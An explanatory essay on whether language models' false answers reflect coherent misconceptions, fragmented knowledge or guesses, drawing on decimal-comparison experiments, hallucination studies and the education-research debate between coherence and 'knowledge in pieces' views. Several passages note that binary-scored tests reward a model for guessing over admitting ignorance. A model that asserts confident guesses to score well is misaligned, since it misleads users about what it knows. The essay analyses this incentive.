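# Are language models' factual errors coherent misconceptions or fragmented knowledge?

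## Three explanations for a false answer

A large language model learns statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and uses them to produce new text, including answers to questions. Some of these answers are false. Researchers usually call a fluent, plausible falsehood a hallucination, but the term covers several different failures and doesn't specify what, if anything, the model has stored about the subject. The false answer may come from a false idea that also shapes many of the model's other answers, it may come from a piece of knowledge that the model uses only in certain contexts, or it may be a guess. Researchers on human learning have argued for forty years about much the same question in students' mistakes.

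A question about decimals shows how hard it can be to tell which explanation is right. In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. When the prompt marked the question with "Q:" and ended in "A:", the model picked 9.11 in all 1,000 runs. When the prompt ended in "Answer:" instead, the model correctly picked 9.8 in all 1,000 runs.

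The wrong answer could come from a coherent misconception, a false idea that the model applies across many contexts and that fits with its other answers. Here the idea would be that the digits after a decimal point form a whole number, so .11 is larger than .8 because 11 is larger than 8. In a transcript in *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons this way and reaches the same wrong answer. A model that applied this rule consistently would also say that 8.12 is larger than 8.7 and that 3.25 is larger than 3.4.

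The error could instead come from a fragment, meaning a piece of knowledge, true or false, that the model uses reliably in some contexts but not in others where it equally applies. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and it answered correctly every time. When they changed "ball" to "sphere" and "box" to "cube", it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. What GPT-4 had learned about balancing things seems to have depended on the everyday words.

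A guess has no stable stored content behind it and varies with irrelevant changes to the question. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn.

Sandoval tested Llama on four more pairs of decimals. It got 8.7 against 8.12, 7.85 against 7.9 and 3.4 against 3.25 right in both layouts, although the whole-number rule gives the wrong answer for all three. The only new pair it got wrong in the "Q:" layout was 10.9 against 10.11, and the other layout gave no clear result for that pair. A misconception is therefore unlikely for Llama, though five pairs is a small sample. A fragment is the natural reading, but even a thousand identical answers are weaker evidence against a guess than they seem, because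 of how models pick their words. Qwen2.5-7B may really apply the rule it wrote out, but one transcript isn't enough to tell, partly because a model's written reasoning often doesn't accurately reflect its internal processes, as Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations come apart when someone rewords the question, asks about a consequence of the answer, or corrects the model.

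| | The question in other words | A question about a consequence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent misconception | The same wrong answer comes back | The answer follows from the false idea | Correcting the underlying idea changes the related answers as well; correcting one answer leaves the idea at work elsewhere |
| Fragment | The answer changes with the context, in a repeatable way | Some answers fit the false claim and others contradict it | The correction holds in contexts like the one where it took place, and the error survives in others |
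| Guess | The answer changes without a pattern | The answer bears no steady relation to the earlier one | There is no false idea to displace; the model needs the missing fact |

The last column matters most in practice. A developer could correct an underlying misconception and expect related answers to change with it, but would have to correct fragments context by context. When a model would otherwise guess, it should output "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule that would encourage this. The test sets a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points.

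Real errors don't fit the table neatly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions, then repeated the ones each model got wrong with different wording and settings. They call an error a semantic illusion if at least one variant produced the right answer (62% of errors) and a confabulation if none did (36%). *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) uses "confabulation" differently, connecting it with random errors. The two labels don't line up with the distinction between misconceptions, fragments and guesses. A model that names the same wrong city every time counts as confabulating, but so does one that names a new wrong city every time, which looks much more like guessing. A semantic illusion requires only one right answer among all the variants, so a lucky guess can pass for knowledge.

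Kim and colleagues then told the models they could answer "I don't know". The share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%, because the models now expressed uncertainty at least once on nearly all of those questions. Most of the errors that had seemed persistent were probably closer to guesses than to firm false ideas.

### Why one model can give conflicting answers

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) describes pretraining, in which the model predicts a token from the tokens before it. The training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how the model turns input into output. Post-training adjusts the weights further to shape how the model answers, for instance by rewarding responses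 that people prefer.

When people then use the model, the weights stay fixed. What changes from one prompt to the next is the activations, the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it processes a particular input. The layout of a question is part of the input just as much as the numbers in it, so a new layout gives new activations and possibly a new answer. Sandoval traced the decimal error to layer 10 of the model's 32 processing layers, and there to attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on earlier ones. Copying the attention patterns from a run with the good layout into a run with the bad one removed the error in every trial, and copying them the other way produced it. The same weights could support either answer, then, and the layout tipped the balance. (The repair did nothing for 10.9 against 10.11, the only other pair that went wrong.)

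*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simpler explanation for errors like this one: a model often receives 9.11 as the tokens "9", "." and "11", and compares the last tokens as if they were whole numbers. That may well be why models are prone to answer 9.11, but it doesn't explain why the error goes away when the layout changes.

Training text gives a model plenty of material for conflicting answers, because the people who wrote it disagree, write fiction and make mistakes. *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, a forum post, goes furthest, arguing that a language model contains many implicit models of the world and switches between them as the context changes, much as an improvising actor switches characters. In the comments, the author summarizes the view as "it's a bunch of fragments". The post supports its argument with illustrations, not an experiment, and one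 commenter replied that post-training is a better explanation, because it rewards a model for guessing instead of admitting ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues make that reply more exact. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least a fifth of birthday questions wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Post-training could teach the model to abstain on these questions. But most tests that developers try to do well on give one point for a right answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing.

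Pretraining can also produce false answers that are much more consistent than guesses. Several models, including GPT-5, have answered that a seahorse emoji exists, which it doesn't. duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* quotes two explanations from Theia Vogel, who investigated the error: the models may have learned a false belief that many people share, or they may have generalised from other sea animals that have an emoji.

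The last step in producing an answer is choosing the words, and the method matters a good deal for telling guesses from other false answers. A model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Under sampling, the program around the model draws a token at random according to those probabilities, so a guess about a birthday tends to come out differently each time. Under deterministic decoding (a "temperature" of zero), the program always takes the most probable token, so a guess comes out the same every time. Sandoval used a temperature of zero, so the thousand runs add little evidence to a single run. If 9.8 and 9.11 were nearly tied, a slight effect of the layout would be enough to produce the same answer in every run. Sampling would reveal the near-tie by producing a mixture of answers.

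Even a wrong answer that a model gives consistently across samples may not be a misconception. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) describes "stubborn hallucinations", in which a model repeatedly gives the same incorrect fact with high confidence. Such an error is too consistent to be an ordinary guess, but it could still be an isolated false fact that doesn't affect the model's other outputs.

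### What "belief" means for a model

A model with a misconception might be said to believe something false on the dispositional view, which treats a belief as a set of tendencies. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's version, on which people who believe something are inclined to do what would get them what they want if that belief and their other beliefs were true. For a language model, a belief would then be a disposition to answer, infer and act as if a claim were true. This definition doesn't depend on whether the model has experiences.

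Chalmers places such standing beliefs in the weights, and the judgments active at a given moment in the activations. On his account, a model that stably gives the same wrong answer seems to have a false belief. If the answer changes with the prompt, the model has no stable belief on the matter, though it may have beliefs relative to a context. Fragmented knowledge fits this second case, which resembles what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, similarly uses "belief" for answers that stay consistent across related questions, and reports that larger models pass its consistency checks more often.

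Many people object to using the word "belief" for language models. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, notes that a bare language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities, and does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot. Shanahan would avoid "belief" in its full sense even for the chatbot, because we normally use the word for creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A text-only chatbot can't, for example, look in a pot to check whether it contains water. Shanahan is giving advice about how to use the word, and thinks it matters less as a system gains access to images, tools or a body.

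*Are language models rational?* (2024) raises a different difficulty. Even if a model's internal states represent the world, they might not be beliefs, because a belief is correct only if it is true, and it isn't obvious that a state that came from predicting text has to meet that standard. Chalmers's partial answer is that post-training typically rewards true answers, and that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs anyway.

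Researchers can study what lies behind a false answer without settling whether models really have beliefs. Chalmers suggests using a thinner notion that doesn't require a mind, in the sense in which a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. Researchers can then test whether a wrong answer recurs across wordings, whether the model's other answers follow from it, and whether the model's internal states resemble those for claims it gets right. "The model believes that 9.11 is larger" becomes shorthand for these patterns of answers, inferences and internal states, and Shanahan doesn't object to that kind of loose talk.

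*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests whether the shorthand is useful, treating belief purely as a device for prediction. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three areas (screening patients for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments) and asked a range of models about each case in 16 ways. Some asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of a model's responses to a case, they inferred a single number, its degree of belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. Talk of belief therefore helps to predict strong models' behaviour, at least on yes-or-no questions with uncertain answers. But the study compared different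 ways of asking about the same thing, and a misconception also has to fit with the model's answers about other things.

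## How researchers on human learning have argued the question

In research on students' mistakes, the standard example is a ball thrown straight up. Ignoring air resistance, only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. Gravity slows the ball to a stop at the top and then speeds it up on the way down. Many students instead describe two forces. They say the hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades until it balances gravity at the top, and then gravity pulls the ball down.

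According to diSessa's *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (2014), instructors once put mistakes like this down to physics being abstract or complicated, and tried to explain it more clearly. From the mid-1970s, researchers who listened closely to students found that they already had a concept of force, just not the physicist's one. Learning physics would then take conceptual change, meaning learning that reorganises existing ideas instead of adding facts to them. Researchers have argued ever since about how well the existing ideas hang together. (diSessa is a leading figure on one side, so this isn't a neutral history.)

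### The case for coherence

The best-known version of the coherence view comes from the psychologist Michael McCloskey, who argued in 1983 that people hold an "impetus theory" of motion. *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004) quotes his definition, in which setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, that keeps it moving. The impetus then drains away, either by itself or because of outside influences, so the object slows down and stops. These two ideas are enough to produce the two-force explanation of the ball, and they also explain why a toy car rolls to a halt. McCloskey thought students brought this theory to class, where it competed with Newton's, and he noted how much it resembled medieval physics.

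Susan Carey, a developmental psychologist, made a similar case about children's biology, drawing on Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions. Kuhn held that rival theories can be incommensurable, meaning that nobody can state the claims of one in the terms of the other. Carey argued that young children don't distinguish being alive from being real or having wishes, so learning more facts about animals won't correct their mistake. They need a new concept of being alive, which is that the bodily machine is still working. Carey contrasted this change with "enrichment", in which a child gains new beliefs but keeps the same concepts.

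Stella Vosniadou's version is more cautious. Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), in *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, argue that young children organise everyday experience into a "framework theory", a skeleton of basic categories and kinds of cause. Infants already distinguish things that move by themselves from things that don't. Once children put something in a category, they assume it has the properties of everything else in that category. Children who treat the Earth as an ordinary physical object will assume that it is flat and still, with something underneath holding it up. When they learn at school that it is a sphere, some of them picture a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside. The picture is wrong, but it's a sensible way to fit the new fact into the old framework. Vosniadou and Skopeliti admit that the word "theory" may mislead, since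 children can't state their framework and don't test it.

The most striking evidence for this view came from Ioannides and Vosniadou in 2002. They interviewed 105 pupils at one Greek school, from kindergarten to ninth grade, and asked 27 questions about simple drawings of things such as a stone on the ground, a stone on a pointed hill, someone pushing an object, and an object in the air. Each time, the pupil had to say whether there was a force on the object, and why. They worked out how someone with one fixed meaning of "force" would answer all the questions, then checked each pupil's answers against that pattern.

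They found four main meanings of force. Some pupils thought of force as something that big or heavy objects simply have, and others as something that objects gain when they start moving and lose when they stop. Force could also be a push or pull, or it could be gravity. Many pupils combined meanings, for instance by saying that every heavy object has one kind of force and moving objects have an extra one. With these combinations included, seven categories covered 93 of the 105 pupils. Younger children tended to associate force with size and weight, and older ones with motion, pushes and gravity.

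### The case for pieces

diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, doubts that students have anything like a theory. On the view that diSessa calls "knowledge in pieces", people understand the physical world through hundreds or thousands of small intuitions called p-prims, short for phenomenological primitives. One of them is that more effort gets more result. People don't derive this from anything and feel no need to explain it; that's just how things are. If an object speeds up for no apparent reason, they're puzzled until they find something that is "working harder" on it.

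The p-prim that more effort gets more result is often right, so it isn't a misconception in itself. It leads to errors when a situation triggers it where it doesn't apply. diSessa and colleagues see the impetus theory as about half a dozen p-prims that occur together in a particular class of situations but often not elsewhere. Jim Minstrell's "facets" are easier to put into words. They are fairly independent explanatory facts, such as "heavier things fall faster", and Minstrell's group has tracked hundreds of them in elementary physics alone.

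In one of diSessa's interviews, a student called J first explained the motion of a thrown ball correctly, with gravity as the only force. When the interviewer asked about the top of the throw, J added a second, upward force that balanced gravity there. The ball is still for an instant at the top, which looks like a balance between opposing forces. J then alternated between the two accounts. An interviewer who had stopped after the first answer would have concluded that J understood the physics, and one who had started by asking about the top might have concluded that J held an impetus theory.

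Michael Ranney found the same kind of split in a larger group. He asked people to predict the paths of a pendulum bob that comes loose in mid-swing and a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. The two situations are physically alike, but only 20% of people predicted matching paths. Even when people said the situations were "fundamentally similar", only 31% of the paths they drew were the same. Anderson and colleagues got a more mixed result in 1992, when they varied features such as mass and speed across tasks like McCloskey's. Students' predictions shifted with the context, but their explanations were fairly consistent. Researchers who mostly ask for explanations may therefore find more coherence than those who mostly ask for predictions.

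diSessa doesn't think students' answers are random. A p-prim is a stable regularity, so the same situation should tend to trigger it again.

### Thirty interviews in the United States

diSessa and colleagues set out to repeat the Greek study with American pupils, and expected to get very similar results. They interviewed nine preschoolers, nine elementary school pupils, six middle school pupils and six high school pupils. Each pupil answered ten sets of questions, and each set showed two situations from the Greek study and asked for a comparison. The interviewers alternated between asking about a "force" and asking about a "push or pull". They scored only what forces a pupil saw, where these came from and how big they were, and ignored the reasons pupils gave. That should have made the pupils look more consistent, because there was less to get out of line.

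Only 5 of the 30 pupils fitted any of the Greek categories on all ten sets. All five were in "gravity and other", a loose category that a pupil could enter more or less by mentioning gravity every time. diSessa and colleagues then relaxed the standard by excluding the preschoolers, whose sometimes fanciful answers were hard to score, and allowing everyone else two misses out of ten. Ten of the remaining 21 pupils qualified, nine of them in the gravity category.

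The result surprised diSessa and colleagues, who looked for a flaw that might explain it. The change of wording didn't explain it. On a question about a rock on the ground, 2 of the 21 older pupils switched answers between the "force" and "push or pull" versions, while 4 switched when they heard exactly the same question twice. Leaving out the extra comparisons made almost no difference either. To check whether the pupils had consistent meanings that weren't on the Greek list, the researchers compared the pupils' answers with one another. If everyone held one of seven meanings, there should have been at least 55 matches, but there were only 11. Random answers would have given almost none (0.02 on average). So the pupils' answers had some structure, but it looked more like 15 or 20 patterns than seven.

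Some of the apparent fragmentation may be noise. The four pupils who changed their answer to an identical question make up about a fifth of the older group, and diSessa and colleagues couldn't tell whether the pupils had made mistakes or responded to something in the context that nobody had noticed.

An extension study used real objects with the same pupils. diSessa and colleagues chose situations that they expected to trigger different p-prims, although the features in the Greek categories (size, motion, stability and so on) gave no reason to treat them differently. The physics is the same for a ball going round in a circle on the end of a string and a ball going round inside a circular tube, but 12 of the 18 older pupils who answered said that the forces were different. When two blocks leaned against each other, 13 of 19 pupils changed their account of the forces depending on which block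 was doing the leaning, although size alone should have decided their answer. When a bell was struck, 11 of the 20 older pupils saw a new kind of force in the vibration, and several described it as travelling outwards from the bell on its own.

Surprisingly, the high school pupils did worse than the elementary pupils on the yo-yo problem. Every older pupil knew that a block moves in the direction of a push, but all six said that a yo-yo standing on its edge would roll away from a gentle pull on its string. It actually rolls towards the pull. Only three of the eight elementary pupils made the same mistake. diSessa and colleagues think that growing experience with spinning things teaches people that forces make round objects spin, a useful idea that gives the wrong answer here.

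These results are strong evidence against the seven Greek categories, but weaker evidence against coherence in general. Thirty pupils is a small sample, and some of the findings are about differences between pupils. If two pupils in the gravity category disagree about the bell, the category is too coarse, but each pupil may still be consistent. A pupil might also hold a richer theory in which strings exert more force than tubes. diSessa and colleagues would answer that anyone who thinks pupils hold such a theory has to say what it is.

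They also never found out why their results differed so much from the Greek ones. They suggest that the interviewers may have worked at a different pace, that Greek pupils may learn about force earlier, or that the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, may have affected the answers. *Dynamis* can also mean strength or power, which might lead a child to say that anything big has force.

### What "coherent" would have to mean

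diSessa and colleagues argue that the two sides can't settle the dispute until they say more exactly what they mean by "coherent", and they propose three things to pin down.

Contextuality is the range of situations in which someone uses an idea. A theory ought to cover many situations, while a p-prim may cover only a few. But there's no neutral way to count situations. Some preschoolers thought a block's colour affected the forces on it, so they saw a difference between two pictures that the interviewers considered identical. Physicists also separate situations that everyday thinking groups together. People say that a pair of scales and someone's karma can both be out of balance, but the physicist's concept applies only to the scales. A researcher who counts situations the way a physics textbook does will therefore almost inevitably find that physicists are coherent and children aren't.

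Relational structure is how the parts of an idea relate to one another, for instance by implying or excluding each other. It can vary independently of contextuality. diSessa and colleagues imagine two bodies of knowledge, one with many elements and tight logical connections, and another with few elements and only loose analogies between them. It isn't obvious which is more coherent.

The last item, specification, is how much a researcher must say about an idea before claiming that someone has it. For a concept like force, they list five aspects: when a force exists, roughly how big it is, what kind of thing it is, how several forces combine, and what a force causes. The Greek questions were mostly about when a force exists. Pupils can agree on that and still differ about the rest, as the bell and yo-yo examples showed.

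In the American study, diSessa and colleagues admit that their interviews reveal almost nothing about how pupils' ideas relate to one another. The Greek study has the same gap. A pupil who uses one idea for objects at rest and another for moving objects counts as consistent in the Greek scoring, even if the two ideas are unrelated. Both studies therefore test whether pupils apply their ideas consistently, but not whether those ideas support one another, which a coherent misconception also requires.

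### Vosniadou's reply and the later studies

Vosniadou and Skopeliti reply that they never expected pupils to be consistent all the time, because a framework theory is only a skeleton and leaves room for different explanations in different situations. They also think that teaching creates much of the fragmentation. A child who believes that night falls because the Sun goes behind the mountains may learn that the Earth turns and add this to the old explanation. Other children work harder to reconcile the two, and produce what Vosniadou and Skopeliti call a synthetic model. In one such model, which is wrong but coherent, the Sun and the Moon stay fixed on opposite sides of a turning Earth, so each part of the Earth faces the Sun by day and the Moon by night.

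Vosniadou also replies that some ways of asking questions create the inconsistency they seem to reveal. This argument is mostly about children's ideas of the Earth. In *Modes of knowing and ways of reasoning in elementary astronomy*, Vosniadou and colleagues (2004) questioned 72 first and third graders in Athens, using either open questions or a choice of answers. With open questions, most children's answers fitted one of a small number of consistent models of the Earth, as in Vosniadou's earlier work. The forced choices gave different results. Props can have an effect too. In *Reconsidering the role of artifacts in reasoning*, Vosniadou, Skopeliti and Ikospentaki (2005) found that when there was a globe in the room, many children answered sometimes from the globe and sometimes from what they already thought, apparently without noticing.

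Vosniadou's critics make the opposite complaint. *Children's representations of the earth*, a study of 59 six-year-olds, found that more children seemed to hold a naive model when tested with open questions and drawings, which are Vosniadou's own methods. Solid models and forced choices brought out more correct answers, but also more inconsistent ones. Neither method is neutral, since a child who can't describe a spherical Earth may still recognise "round" as the right answer, and a child who draws a flat line may only mean the ground outside. Nobes, Frede and Panagiotaki (2022) point out that children can't observe the Earth's shape, so those who understand that it's a sphere must have learned this from their culture. Children could easily pick up the right phrase that way long before understanding what follows from it.

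Douglas Clark and others gathered more evidence about force by interviewing pupils in several countries. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) reviews the whole series. In an early follow-up, researchers scored 32 Turkish pupils by both the Greek and the American rules. Under either set of rules, the pupils' consistency fell between the two original results, but closer to the American one. A larger study of 201 pupils in Mexico, China, the Philippines, Turkey and the United States again suggested that the scoring didn't cause the gap between the original studies. It also found differences between countries, but they were too small to explain the gap.

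Clark and colleagues then combined the Turkish interviews, 78 in all, to compare two cities that share a national curriculum. About 10% of the pupils stuck to one meaning of force on all ten sets of questions, and about 55% did so with two misses allowed. Consistency didn't differ between the cities, but it did vary with age. With two misses allowed, 27% of preschoolers and 74% of high school pupils were consistent by the Greek scoring. Pupils' specialism also seemed to matter. By the American scoring, seven of the eight science and mathematics students were consistent, but only one of the seven social science students was.

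This pattern is evidence against the idea that children start with coherent ideas, which teaching then breaks up. It isn't decisive, because older pupils often fell into the gravity category, which can hide a good deal of inconsistency. The youngest pupils in Mexico, China and the Philippines were also about as consistent as the older ones there. Even so, no later study in the series came close to the original 90%. Clark and colleagues also note a weakness in all these studies, which partly test what pupils mean by the word "force". It would be better to ask where a stone will go and why.

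The two sides have since moved closer together. Vosniadou and Skopeliti accept that p-prims may exist, but think children organise them into larger structures early on. Researchers on the other side accept that pieces of knowledge can settle into stable patterns. According to Clark and colleagues, the two sides still disagree about which pieces have the most influence and how the stable patterns form and change.

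### Coherence at different levels

Researchers disagree partly because they look at different levels of detail. A young child may give three explanations for nightfall: the Sun goes behind the mountains, clouds cover it, or it has gone to another country. A researcher who compares these explanations will call the child inconsistent. But in all three, as Vosniadou and Skopeliti note, the Earth stays still while things in the sky move or change, so the child is consistent at that more general level.

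The psychologist Michelene Chi distinguishes three kinds of error. A false belief is a single wrong claim, such as that the heart puts oxygen into the blood. A flawed mental model is a set of claims that fit together but are wrong as a whole. For example, many students think that blood flows from the heart to the body and straight back, with no separate trip through the lungs. A category mistake is putting a thing in the wrong basic category. Chi found that many students treat heat, electricity and light as entities, when physicists regard them as processes.

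Chi also argues that people tend to look for a single agent that makes things happen step by step, as Vosniadou (2019) summarises in *The Development of Students' Understanding of Science*. This is a mistake when explaining diffusion or natural selection, where the result comes from many simultaneous interactions.

A student could therefore contradict themselves about heat from one question to the next and still make the same category mistake every time, treating heat as a substance. A teacher who corrected the student's mistaken beliefs one by one would probably keep finding new ones.

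But defending coherence this way can make the claim untestable, because almost any set of answers will fit a vague enough framework. diSessa and colleagues object that researchers have to show which ideas are fundamental and which are details, not just declare it. A claim about a deep category is worth testing only if it rules out some answers in advance. Chi's claim about heat does, because a student who thinks of heat as a process shouldn't talk about it being trapped or used up.

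### What correction does to people

The advice for teachers depends on which view is right. If students have theories, the obvious approach is to argue them out of those theories. Posner and colleagues wrote in 1982 that for this to work, students must become dissatisfied with the old idea and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful. Teachers who follow this approach present evidence that conflicts with what students believe. But Vosniadou points out that students don't always feel the conflict. They may explain the evidence away, or hold both ideas without noticing that the two clash.

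If students' knowledge is in pieces, it makes more sense to find a useful piece and extend it. Brown and Clement took this approach in 1989 to teach that a table pushes up on a book. Students usually deny this but accept that a springy object pushes up. After about 20 minutes of teaching, they came to see hard surfaces as slightly springy too, and the change lasted. They didn't have to give up any idea they already had. Vosniadou objects that this approach gives teachers no guidance about intuitions that aren't useful to build on.

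Vosniadou advises teaching slowly, choosing the order of topics carefully, and making students aware of what they already assume. Vosniadou and Skopeliti support this with a study of 79 third and fifth graders in Athens, only seven of whom could explain day and night correctly at the start. Each child read a short text in which another child gave either the everyday explanation or the scientific one, then recalled it and explained day and night again. Of the children who began with an everyday explanation and read the scientific text, all but one distorted it. One boy, for example, wrote that when the Earth turns, the Sun moves to another country.

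Afterwards, a girl called Irene correctly wrote that the Earth causes night by turning around itself. But her drawing hadn't changed and still gave the Moon a part in causing night. Anyone who read only her sentence would have concluded that the correction had worked.

The texts in that study didn't identify the correct explanation for the children. In a refutation text, the writer states a common mistake, says that it's wrong, and explains the right idea. In *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, a meta-analysis of 44 comparisons with nearly 3,900 participants, Schroeder and Kucera (2022) found that people learned about 0.4 standard deviations more from refutation texts than from control texts. The usual explanation is that readers have both ideas in mind at once and notice that they conflict. If Chi is right, refutation texts should work best on single false beliefs and less well on category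 mistakes. But a higher test score doesn't show what has happened to the old idea.

Shtulman and Valcarcel looked for the old idea more directly in 2012, by asking 150 college students to judge scientific statements true or false as quickly as they could. Intuition agrees with science on some of the statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflicts with it on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". The students were slower and less accurate when the two conflicted, in all ten subjects tested, from astronomy and mechanics to genetics and fractions. The old intuitions still seemed to interfere years after the students had learned the science.

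Vosniadou describes a 2013 study by Kelemen and colleagues in which even expert scientists, under time pressure, became likely to accept unscientific explanations that give natural phenomena a purpose. In 2014, Masson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged whether simple electric circuits were correct. When a circuit was wrong, experts showed more activity than novices in areas involved in inhibition, perhaps because they were suppressing a misconception they still had. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because those areas are active in many other tasks.

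Vosniadou concludes that old ideas persist alongside scientific knowledge, and that giving a coherent answer depends partly on suppressing the wrong idea. These experiments can't show what form the old ideas take, because a surviving theory and a few surviving p-prims would both slow people down.

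## Applying the dispute to language models

P-prims and framework theories are claims about people, who learn physics partly by pushing and dropping things. In *Large Language Models and Knowledge in Pieces as Epistemological Laboratories*, a master's thesis in physics at the University of Bologna, Girani (2026) asks how much of diSessa's side of the argument applies to language models. Girani compares diSessa's theory and language models point by point, looking for parts that play similar roles even though they are different kinds of thing.

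The elements in diSessa's theory are p-prims, which come from physical experience, while those in a language model are tokens, which are only units of text. In both cases, the result depends on the way many elements combine in a particular context. When the interviewer asked J about the top of the throw, J noticed a different feature of the situation and gave a different answer, without learning anything new about the ball. A model's attention mechanism similarly selects what matters in the context, though it does so by calculation.

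Girani sees a bigger difference in how models and people learn. A model learns to predict text, while according to diSessa, people learn physics mostly by changing when they use the ideas they already have, until they see situations differently.

On this account, experts' knowledge does become systematic, but they have to build the system. diSessa and Sherin describe a mature concept by its span (the range of contexts in which it works) and its alignment (whether it gives matching results across them). One example is proper time in relativity, the time between two events measured in a frame where both happen at the same place. Students in a study by Levrini and diSessa first took it to be the time measured by someone moving with the object. That worked for a clock, but when a laser pulse crossed a train carriage, most of them wrongly chose the carriage's time because it was no longer clear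 what "the object" was. Girani argues that the coherence of a language model's text also emerges from many local regularities, with no explicit theory to guarantee it.

The comparison is weakest on error. Girani thinks a model's hallucinations are unlike a student's misplaced p-prims because a model has no experience to misapply. He attributes them instead to the gap between plausible text and reliable knowledge. This explanation treats all false answers as one kind. But fragmented knowledge need not come from experience, and GPT-4's answers about balls and boxes changed with the wording much as J's changed with the question.

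Girani concludes that language models don't understand things as people do, because they lack bodily experience and direct access to the world, but that they are useful tools for thinking about human knowledge. The thesis gathers no new data, so it can't show that models' errors are fragmented. Its most useful point is that a system can produce coherent answers without anyone having given it a theory. So a researcher can't infer a theory from coherent answers alone. But a model could have learned a theory in training, and there is an argument that it should.

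### The case for compact theories

Yildirim and Paul note that a language model has far too few weights to memorise its training text, so it has to compress it. Compression is closely related to prediction, because a regularity that helps to predict the next word also removes the need to store that word separately. A compact model of the physical world would help with both. For example, anyone who knows a ball's position and velocity and the pull of gravity can work out its path without a record of every throw. The training text describes a world of objects and forces, so Yildirim and Paul speculate that compressing it could recover some of that world's structure.

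The same pressure could favour false theories. The whole-number rule gives an answer for every pair of decimals and is much shorter than a list of wrong comparisons. If many people make their mistakes by following a rule, a model can predict those mistakes most compactly by learning the rule. On this view, we should expect models to have coherent misconceptions wherever people do.

Yildirim and Paul admit that this involves "a leap of faith". There are many ways to compress the same text, and some capture only rough statistical patterns. The best evidence they had in 2023 came from small models trained on artificial domains such as the board game Othello, where a model can train on more than a million examples and every square has its own token. Ordinary text has far fewer examples of most physical situations and no token for each force. A detailed model of the world may also take a lot of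 computation to use, when a cruder one is good enough for most purposes. They therefore expect most language models to acquire only limited or partial knowledge of the world.

Compression favors learning a theory only when the theory takes less space to store than the facts it replaces. This is probably true for a subject that people write about constantly and in which one rule answers many questions. A model gains little from a theory of a subject that comes up rarely, or one with no pattern, such as birthdays. The compression argument therefore gives no reason to expect every error to be of the same kind.

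### Where the comparison with pupils breaks down

A language model learns from millions of authors who contradict one another, far more people than a pupil hears from. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) used a toy encyclopedia to show how this can affect a model. A third of the encyclopedia's authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels.

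The trained network contradicted itself across articles, but each article read as if it had a single author. About 31% of its articles fitted the first group's beliefs, 33% fitted the second's, and the other 36% fitted only the authors who believed everything. Andreas then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's internal activations. The probe identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy from the network's state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first group's articles, the network produced that group's statements 89% of the time.

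The network had in effect learned several sets of beliefs and a way to select the one that applied. That is also a compact way to store a library of conflicting texts, so the argument from compression doesn't imply a single theory. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to believe anything, because the beliefs belong to the authors it is imitating. Real models can contradict themselves even within a single text. An early GPT-3 model wrote a story for Andreas in which the narrator says they had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, then says she always used to make it for them.

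A pupil's contradictory answers are evidence against the pupil having a theory, but a model's could come from two coherent theories held by different kinds of author. It therefore matters whether researchers who borrow the interview method ask all their questions in one conversation or start a new one for each. In one conversation, the early answers narrow down which kind of author the model imitates, so the model may look more coherent than its stored knowledge is. In separate conversations, the model could imitate a different kind of author for each question. It's best to use both methods and compare the results.

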